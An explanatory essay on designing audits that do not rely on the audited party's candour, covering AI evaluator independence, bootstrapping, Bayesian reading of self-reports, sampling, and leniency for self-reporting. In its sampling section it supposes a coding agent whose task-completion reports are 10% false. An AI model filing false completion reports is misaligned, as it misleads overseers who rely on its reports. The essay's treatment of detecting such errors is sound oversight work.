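So far, AI law has relied more on disclosure than on audits. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required yearly outside audits of the largest AI developers. The law that California passed in 2025 instead makes large developers publish their safety procedures, summarise their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Like the False Claims Act, this gives developers a reason to avoid claims they know to be untrue, but it doesn't require independent checks of the claims they believe. The European Union's voluntary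 code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, goes further. Developers that sign it agree to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, with exceptions, such as when they can't find a qualified evaluator.

Developers moved further towards outside evaluators and audits in 2026. How much these checks can add depends on who selects and pays the evaluators and what access they have, which the word "independent" doesn't specify. The Gujarat auditors were outsiders with licences and limited terms, and they still passed factories that broke the law. An evaluator that the developer selects, pays and can choose not to rehire is in much the same position. An AI evaluator also depends on the developer for access to unreleased models and internal records, whereas the agencies in Gujarat could arrive unannounced and take their own readings.

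## How to design an audit that does not rest on candour

An AI evaluator who cannot see a developer's internal records may have to rely on the developer's statements. She could ask how carefully the developer prepared them, but the answer would also come from the developer. Philosophers have studied this problem using the example of a car's fuel gauge.

### The gauge that checks itself

In an example Jonathan Vogel published in 2000, a driver called Roxanne has no independent evidence that her fuel gauge works. On the first day it reads "full", so she believes the tank is full. She then notes that the gauge reads "full" and the tank is full, and concludes the reading was correct. The next day it reads "¼", and she reasons in the same way. After ten days she has counted ten correct readings and no errors, so she infers the gauge is reliable.

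Using a source's own reports as evidence that the source is reliable is what philosophers call bootstrapping. In a standard example, Roxanne assumes that each reading on her fuel gauge is correct, and after ten readings she concludes that the gauge is accurate. She would have counted ten correct readings even if the needle had moved at random, so her count is no evidence that the gauge is accurate. An auditor makes the same mistake if she treats a company's five years of favourable self-assessments as a record of five years of compliance.

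Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that many theories of knowledge permit this reasoning because they let a source justify beliefs before anyone has reason to think the source reliable. But requiring that reason first also causes trouble, as Cohen explains in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification* (2010). We would need to know that our senses are reliable before trusting them, and we seem unable to find that out without using them. Wright extends the problem to memory in *Frictional Coherentism* (2011) and calls the bootstrapping alternative "clearly unacceptable".

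Several philosophers have tried to escape the dilemma. Becker (2013), in *Why reliabilism does not permit easy knowledge*, defends reliabilism, which holds roughly that knowledge comes from reliable processes. He argues that the objection depends on too crude a notion of reliability. Peter Markie, in *Easy knowledge*, questions whether Cohen's bootstrapping case is possible as described. Others accept some bootstrapping about perception.

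An auditor doesn't have to settle this dispute. It is hardest to settle for perception as a whole, because we have no other way of observing the world to check it against. *Does Suppositional Reasoning Solve the Bootstrapping Problem?* gives the example of a person who tests her colour vision by looking at coloured cards and believing that each one is the colour it looks. Roxanne, by contrast, can check a fuel gauge by putting a measured amount of fuel into an empty tank and seeing whether the needle moves to the right place.

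Comparing a party's answers with one another can still expose errors. If a site reports servicing 40 machines in March but says elsewhere that it owns only 30, the auditor has a discrepancy to investigate. But both numbers may be wrong even if they are consistent.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose an auditor asks 1,000 companies whether they comply with a rule, and 70% of them actually do. Of the companies that comply, 98% say so, and the other 2% wrongly think they don't. Of those that don't comply, 85% say they do.

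| | Say they comply | Say they don't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 686 | 14 | 700 |
| Don't comply | 255 | 45 | 300 |
| Total | 941 | 59 | 1,000 |

Before reading a company's answer, the auditor should put the probability that it complies at 70%. If the company says yes, that probability rises only to about 73%. If it says no, the probability that it doesn't comply rises from 30% to about 76%.

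Bayes' rule explains the difference:

odds after the answer = odds before × (chance of the answer if compliant / chance of the answer if not)

For a yes, the fraction is 0.98/0.85, or about 1.15, which hardly changes the odds of compliance. For a no, it is 0.02/0.15, so the odds fall by a factor of 7.5. Roxanne's perfect record has a fraction of exactly 1, because she would get it whether or not the gauge worked.

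The rule also shows why a long questionnaire can mislead. If an auditor asks about compliance in ten ways and treats ten yes answers as independent evidence, she will calculate a probability of about 91%. But if all ten answers come from the same mistaken belief or decision to lie, the correct figure is still about 73%.

To make a yes more informative, the auditor has to reduce the share of non-compliant companies that give it. In Höglinger and Jann's games, cheaters admitted cheating far more often when a computer could have recorded what they did. If the prospect of a check cut the share of non-compliant companies answering yes from 85% to 30%, a company that answered yes would be about 88% likely to be compliant, and the auditor would receive 210 admissions instead of 45.

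Admissions are more informative than claims of compliance only while companies have little reason to make false admissions. Companies may also admit things selectively, for example by reporting a late form but not a leak.

### Records and who chooses them

Instead of asking a worker "Are you careful?", an auditor can ask about particular jobs and compare her answers with a record. This gives her less to remember and less room to define "careful" in her own favour, and it makes lying riskier.

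It matters who picks the jobs. The maintenance worker who follows the procedure 82% of the time can easily find three good examples if the auditor asks for some. If the auditor picks three jobs at random instead, the chance that all three are good is about 55%, and with ten jobs it falls to about 14%.

Records have weaknesses too. The audited party often keeps its own records, and it can alter a handwritten form more easily than an automatic log that someone else stores. A record may also measure something slightly different from what matters. The power log shows that the worker cut the power, but not that she waited for the blades to stop. If she knows the auditor looks only at the log, she can pass the audit by switching the machine off for a second.

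### Disguised repeats

An auditor can test whether inspectors are consistent by having them judge the same case twice, rather than by asking them. She can take an old inspection report, change the serial number and send it back among new ones to see whether the verdict changes. She can also test for bias by changing a detail that shouldn't matter, such as whether the machine belongs to the inspector's friend, and checking whether verdicts are more lenient for friends across many such pairs.

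High agreement can mean little when most cases get the same verdict. An inspector who passed 90% of machines at random would agree with herself 82% of the time, because she would pass both copies in 81% of pairs and fail both in 1%. The auditor should therefore include plenty of borderline cases. Even then, the test can't detect a mistake the inspector makes every time. Paper reports also leave out what she would hear or smell beside a real machine.

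### Asking people who see the work

An auditor can ask the next person to open a machine, who may know whether the worker before him left it safe. He has less of a stake in her reputation than she does, so asking him can reduce both honest mistakes in her favour and deliberate shading of the truth. But he sees only part of her work, and he may protect her if he skips the same step himself. In Vazire's research, friends and relatives gave flattering ratings but still ranked people in roughly the right order, so informants may be more useful for deciding whom to check than for deciding who meets a standard.

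Two informants who heard the same rumour provide no more evidence than one. AI models can also share mistakes, as Kaddour and colleagues found when they tested three coding models.

### How many answers to check

Suppose a company has 5,000 reports in which a coding agent claims to have finished a task, and 10% of them are false. An auditor who checks one at random has a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. If she checks n reports,

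chance of finding at least one false report = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

With 29 checks, the chance is 95.3%. Rarer errors need more checks.

| Share of reports that are false | Checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

These numbers hardly depend on whether the company has 5,000 reports or 5 million. The auditor needs fewer checks for a small set. If five of 50 reports are false, 22 checks are enough.

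Finding a false report is easier than measuring how common false reports are. If one of the 29 reports is false, the best estimate of the rate is about 3%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 18%. If none is false, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 10%. That limit may be low enough for reports about spelling mistakes, but not for reports about brake repairs.

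The calculation assumes she picks the reports at random and recognises every false one. If her checks miss half the false reports, a 10% error rate looks like 5%, and she needs 59 checks. If the company chooses the reports, or has time to correct them before she arrives, the formula doesn't apply.

Checks can also improve conduct. The US Department of Labor describes an evaluation of workplace safety inspections among employers with high injury rates. Inspections at workplaces randomly chosen from a priority list reduced serious injuries and illnesses by an average of 9%, or 2.4 injuries over five years, compared with other workplaces on the list. Random selection makes this good evidence that the inspections caused the improvement, though the evaluation doesn't show that employers' reports became more truthful. An auditor with few staff could likewise concentrate on risky sites and choose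 among them at random.

### Who appoints the auditor

In Gujarat, false passes fell by 80% after a reform that included auditors whom the factories neither picked nor paid. But whoever appoints an auditor may want a particular result. A ministry that urgently needs suppliers, for example, may prefer an auditor who passes them.

Someone also has to check the auditor, but neither of them has to be infallible if their errors are independent. If the auditor misses 20% of violations and a second inspector independently misses 20% of those, together they miss only 4%. If both use the same faulty meter, they may miss the same violations, and the combined miss rate may still be 20%.

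### Leniency for those who report themselves

An audit can also reward admissions. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, model how large the reward should be. A violator who stays silent faces some chance of an inspection and a fine if the inspector finds the violation. It does better by reporting itself if

fine for reporting ≤ chance of inspection × fine for violators caught later

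Suppose a regulator inspects 10% of firms and fines violators £100,000. A violator that stays silent pays £10,000 on average, so it will report itself if the fine for doing so is no more than £10,000. (In the model, a violator reports even if the two amounts are equal.) If the reduced fine is £10,000, breaking the rule still costs the firm £10,000, so the discount doesn't make violations more attractive.

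Now suppose that 200 of 1,000 firms break the rule and each inspection costs £2,000.

| | Without self-reporting | With self-reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Firms subject to inspection | 1,000 | 800 |
| Inspections | 100 | 80 |
| Cost of inspections | £200,000 | £160,000 |
| Violators fined, on average | 20 | 200 |
| Fine per violator | £100,000 | £10,000 |
| Total fines | £2 million | £2 million |

The regulator saves £40,000 and learns about all 200 violations instead of 20. Violators that dislike risk also benefit, because they pay £10,000 for certain instead of facing a one-in-ten chance of losing £100,000. But the regulator now has to collect 180 more fines, which wipes out the saving if each one costs more than about £222 to process.

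The model works even if violators are dishonest, but only if the regulator keeps inspecting firms that report no violation. If those inspections stop, violators who stay silent face no fine, so even a small fine for a reported violation will keep them quiet. If inspections miss 30% of violations, the fine for a reported violation can be no more than £7,000, or violators will stay silent. Kaplow and Shavell also show that if every violator reports itself and inspectors sometimes make mistakes, the regulator will punish only innocent firms for false denials.

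Real violators often stay silent, and Kaplow and Shavell suggest why. The discount may be too small. Some firms underestimate the risk or the fine, while others know the regulator is unlikely to catch them. If a firm in the example puts its own risk at 2%, it expects silence to cost £2,000 and won't pay £10,000 to report itself. Other firms don't know they have broken a rule. They may not realise, for example, that a chemical they use is listed as toxic. In the error model, leniency reduces shading, though it may also give firms a reason to look for violations they would otherwise miss.

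Firms must also believe they will get the discount. If a firm in the example thinks it has only an even chance of paying £10,000 instead of £100,000, it will expect reporting to cost £55,000 on average and will keep quiet. Gaskin's *What Enforcement Record Says About Timely Disclosure* looked at nearly two dozen US enforcement actions and concluded that the credit the Justice Department calls "guaranteed" may still be uncertain.

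### What firms disclosed

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced its own form of leniency in 1995. The EPA waives the part of a fine that reflects the seriousness of a violation if the firm finds the violation through systematic audits, discloses it within 21 days, corrects it within 60 days and meets several other conditions. The agency can still recover whatever the firm gained by breaking the rule.

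*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared the violations that firms disclosed under this policy with those that the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations but only 17% of the others. The telephone company GTE, for example, disclosed 511 failures to notify authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. The EPA also proposed lower fines for disclosed violations, even before any discount, which suggests that most were relatively minor.

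Part of this difference comes from the policy, which excludes repeated violations and those that cause serious harm. Some missing reports also matter, for example when firefighters need to know what a building contains. Still, an auditor shouldn't assume that a firm has disclosed its worst problem just because it has disclosed something.

In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) matched 688 facilities that had disclosed violations with others in the same industries that hadn't, but that had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement over the previous two years. The disclosing facilities went on to have 20% fewer accidental and other non-routine releases of toxic chemicals than the matched facilities, and regulators inspected them 17% less often.

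Only facilities with no recent violations clearly improved. Their releases fell by 23%, and so did their inspections. Among facilities with recent violations, releases fell by an estimated 7%, which could easily be chance, and there was no evidence of fewer inspections. Disclosure therefore seems to be a useful sign of good conduct mainly when a facility already has a clean record.

The study has two weaknesses. First, facilities chose whether to disclose, so something else, such as a new manager, might have led to both the disclosure and the fall in releases. Second, the figures for toxic releases come from the facilities' own reports to the EPA. A facility that became more careful might report more of its releases, which would hide some of its improvement, while one that became less candid would appear to improve. Counting the violations that inspectors found would have caused a different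 problem, because inspectors find fewer violations when they make fewer inspections. The later journal version, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), concludes that disclosing firms improved their compliance and environmental performance, and so deserved the reduced scrutiny.

### Why audits should keep self-assessment

Self-assessments are useful even to a regulator that does its own inspections, because they are cheap and help it decide where to look. In the example of 1,000 companies, 59 said they didn't comply, and 45 of those were in fact violating the rules. To find 45 violators at random, the regulator would need to inspect about 150 companies. Inspecting the 59 would find as many with 91 fewer visits.

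Companies can also check things that outsiders lack the resources to check. Pfaff and Sanchirico describe how Occidental Petroleum had to monitor 140,000 points at its Texas plants for possible leaks, which produced between 4 and 7 million measurements. A regulator could not repeat all of that work, but it could repeat a random sample. Staff also know about near misses, worries and intentions that never appear in any record.

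Looking for problems can help a company correct them, even if nobody outside reads the results. An environmental regulator told Toffel and Short that storage tanks must stand inside a barrier large enough to hold the contents if a tank bursts. A company that checks its barriers can repair a crack before a spill.

These benefits shrink if a company fears that its findings will be used against it. Pfaff and Sanchirico point out that courts can order a company to hand over its self-audits and that employees may leak them, so it may search less thoroughly. Some US states responded by keeping self-audits out of court, but secrecy also stops outsiders from checking them. Leniency for problems the company finds and corrects seems a better solution, because it leaves the evidence available. The EPA also offers special terms to new owners who want a "clean start", which makes sense because they have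 less reason to excuse their predecessors' violations.

Self-assessments also create legal responsibility. An attestation is a party's formal statement that it meets a requirement. It may be weak evidence that the party complies, but once a manager has signed it, a court can ask what he knew and whether he checked. If the regulator never asks for one, the manager can more easily claim later that nobody told him about the requirement.

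### One questionnaire, question by question

Suppose the auditor inherits this form for the site's maintenance inspectors:

1. Do you always cut the power before opening a machine?
2. Do you judge all machines by the same standard?
3. Why did you pass the last machine you inspected?
4. Have you ever signed for a check you didn't make?
5. Would you report your own mistakes?
6. I confirm that my answers are true. (Signature)

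The auditor asks about specific jobs, because "Do you always cut the power?" invites everybody to say yes. She picks ten of each inspector's jobs from the past two weeks and asks about each one, "Did you cut the power before opening this machine?" Inspectors can answer "yes", "no" or "don't remember", and she tells them beforehand that she will compare some answers with the power log. If an inspector says yes for all ten jobs and the log shows that the power was cut for only eight, two answers are probably wrong, but the auditor can't tell whether the inspector forgot or lied. She should also watch some jobs, because the log can't show whether people waited for the blades to stop.

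She removes the question about standards because inspectors can't observe their own consistency. Over the next two months, she gives each inspector 60 written cases, ten of them disguised repeats of hard ones. Ten pairs are too few to rank individuals, so she combines the results to measure consistency across the site. In half the pairs, she changes only the owner's name, to test for favouritism.

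Instead of "Why did you pass it?", she asks "Which checks did you make on this machine?", and she asks it the same day. To find out whether fatigue affects verdicts, she compares pass rates early and late in the shift. If the true rates are 90% and 95%, she needs over 400 machines from each period for a good chance of detecting the difference. One inspector may not see that many in a year, so this result too may describe only the site. She also has to make sure the site doesn't save its easiest machines for the end of the day.

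Inspectors currently gain nothing by admitting to false signatures, so she limits the question to the past three months, adds the option "once or twice" and offers leniency to anyone who confesses before a fixed date. After that date, she checks a random sample of signatures. Kaplow and Shavell's rule suggests how lenient the site must be. If losing his job would cost an inspector £30,000 and he thinks he has a 5% chance of being caught, he will confess only if the penalty for confessing costs him no more than £1,500. Retraining might be mild enough, but a month's suspension without pay probably isn't. If at least 10% of signatures are false, checking 29 will probably find one. If the inspectors sign for brakes, where even 1% false signatures would be dangerous, she needs to check 299 to be as likely to find one at that rate.

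People tend to predict their own behaviour too favourably, so the auditor asks inspectors which of their own mistakes they have reported in the past six months, rather than whether they would report one. She then compares their answers with the site's incident register. An inspector who lists none may have made none, so she also looks at faults that colleagues found soon after his inspections. If they found six faults and he reported no mistakes, she has a reason to investigate, though some of the faults may have developed after he left.

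She keeps the signature but changes what people sign. Each inspector confirms that he has answered the questions about particular jobs as accurately as he can and marked any jobs he doesn't remember. The site manager signs a separate statement of which records he compared with the answers, who chose them and what discrepancies he found. He doesn't attest that his staff always cut the power, because he can't know that.
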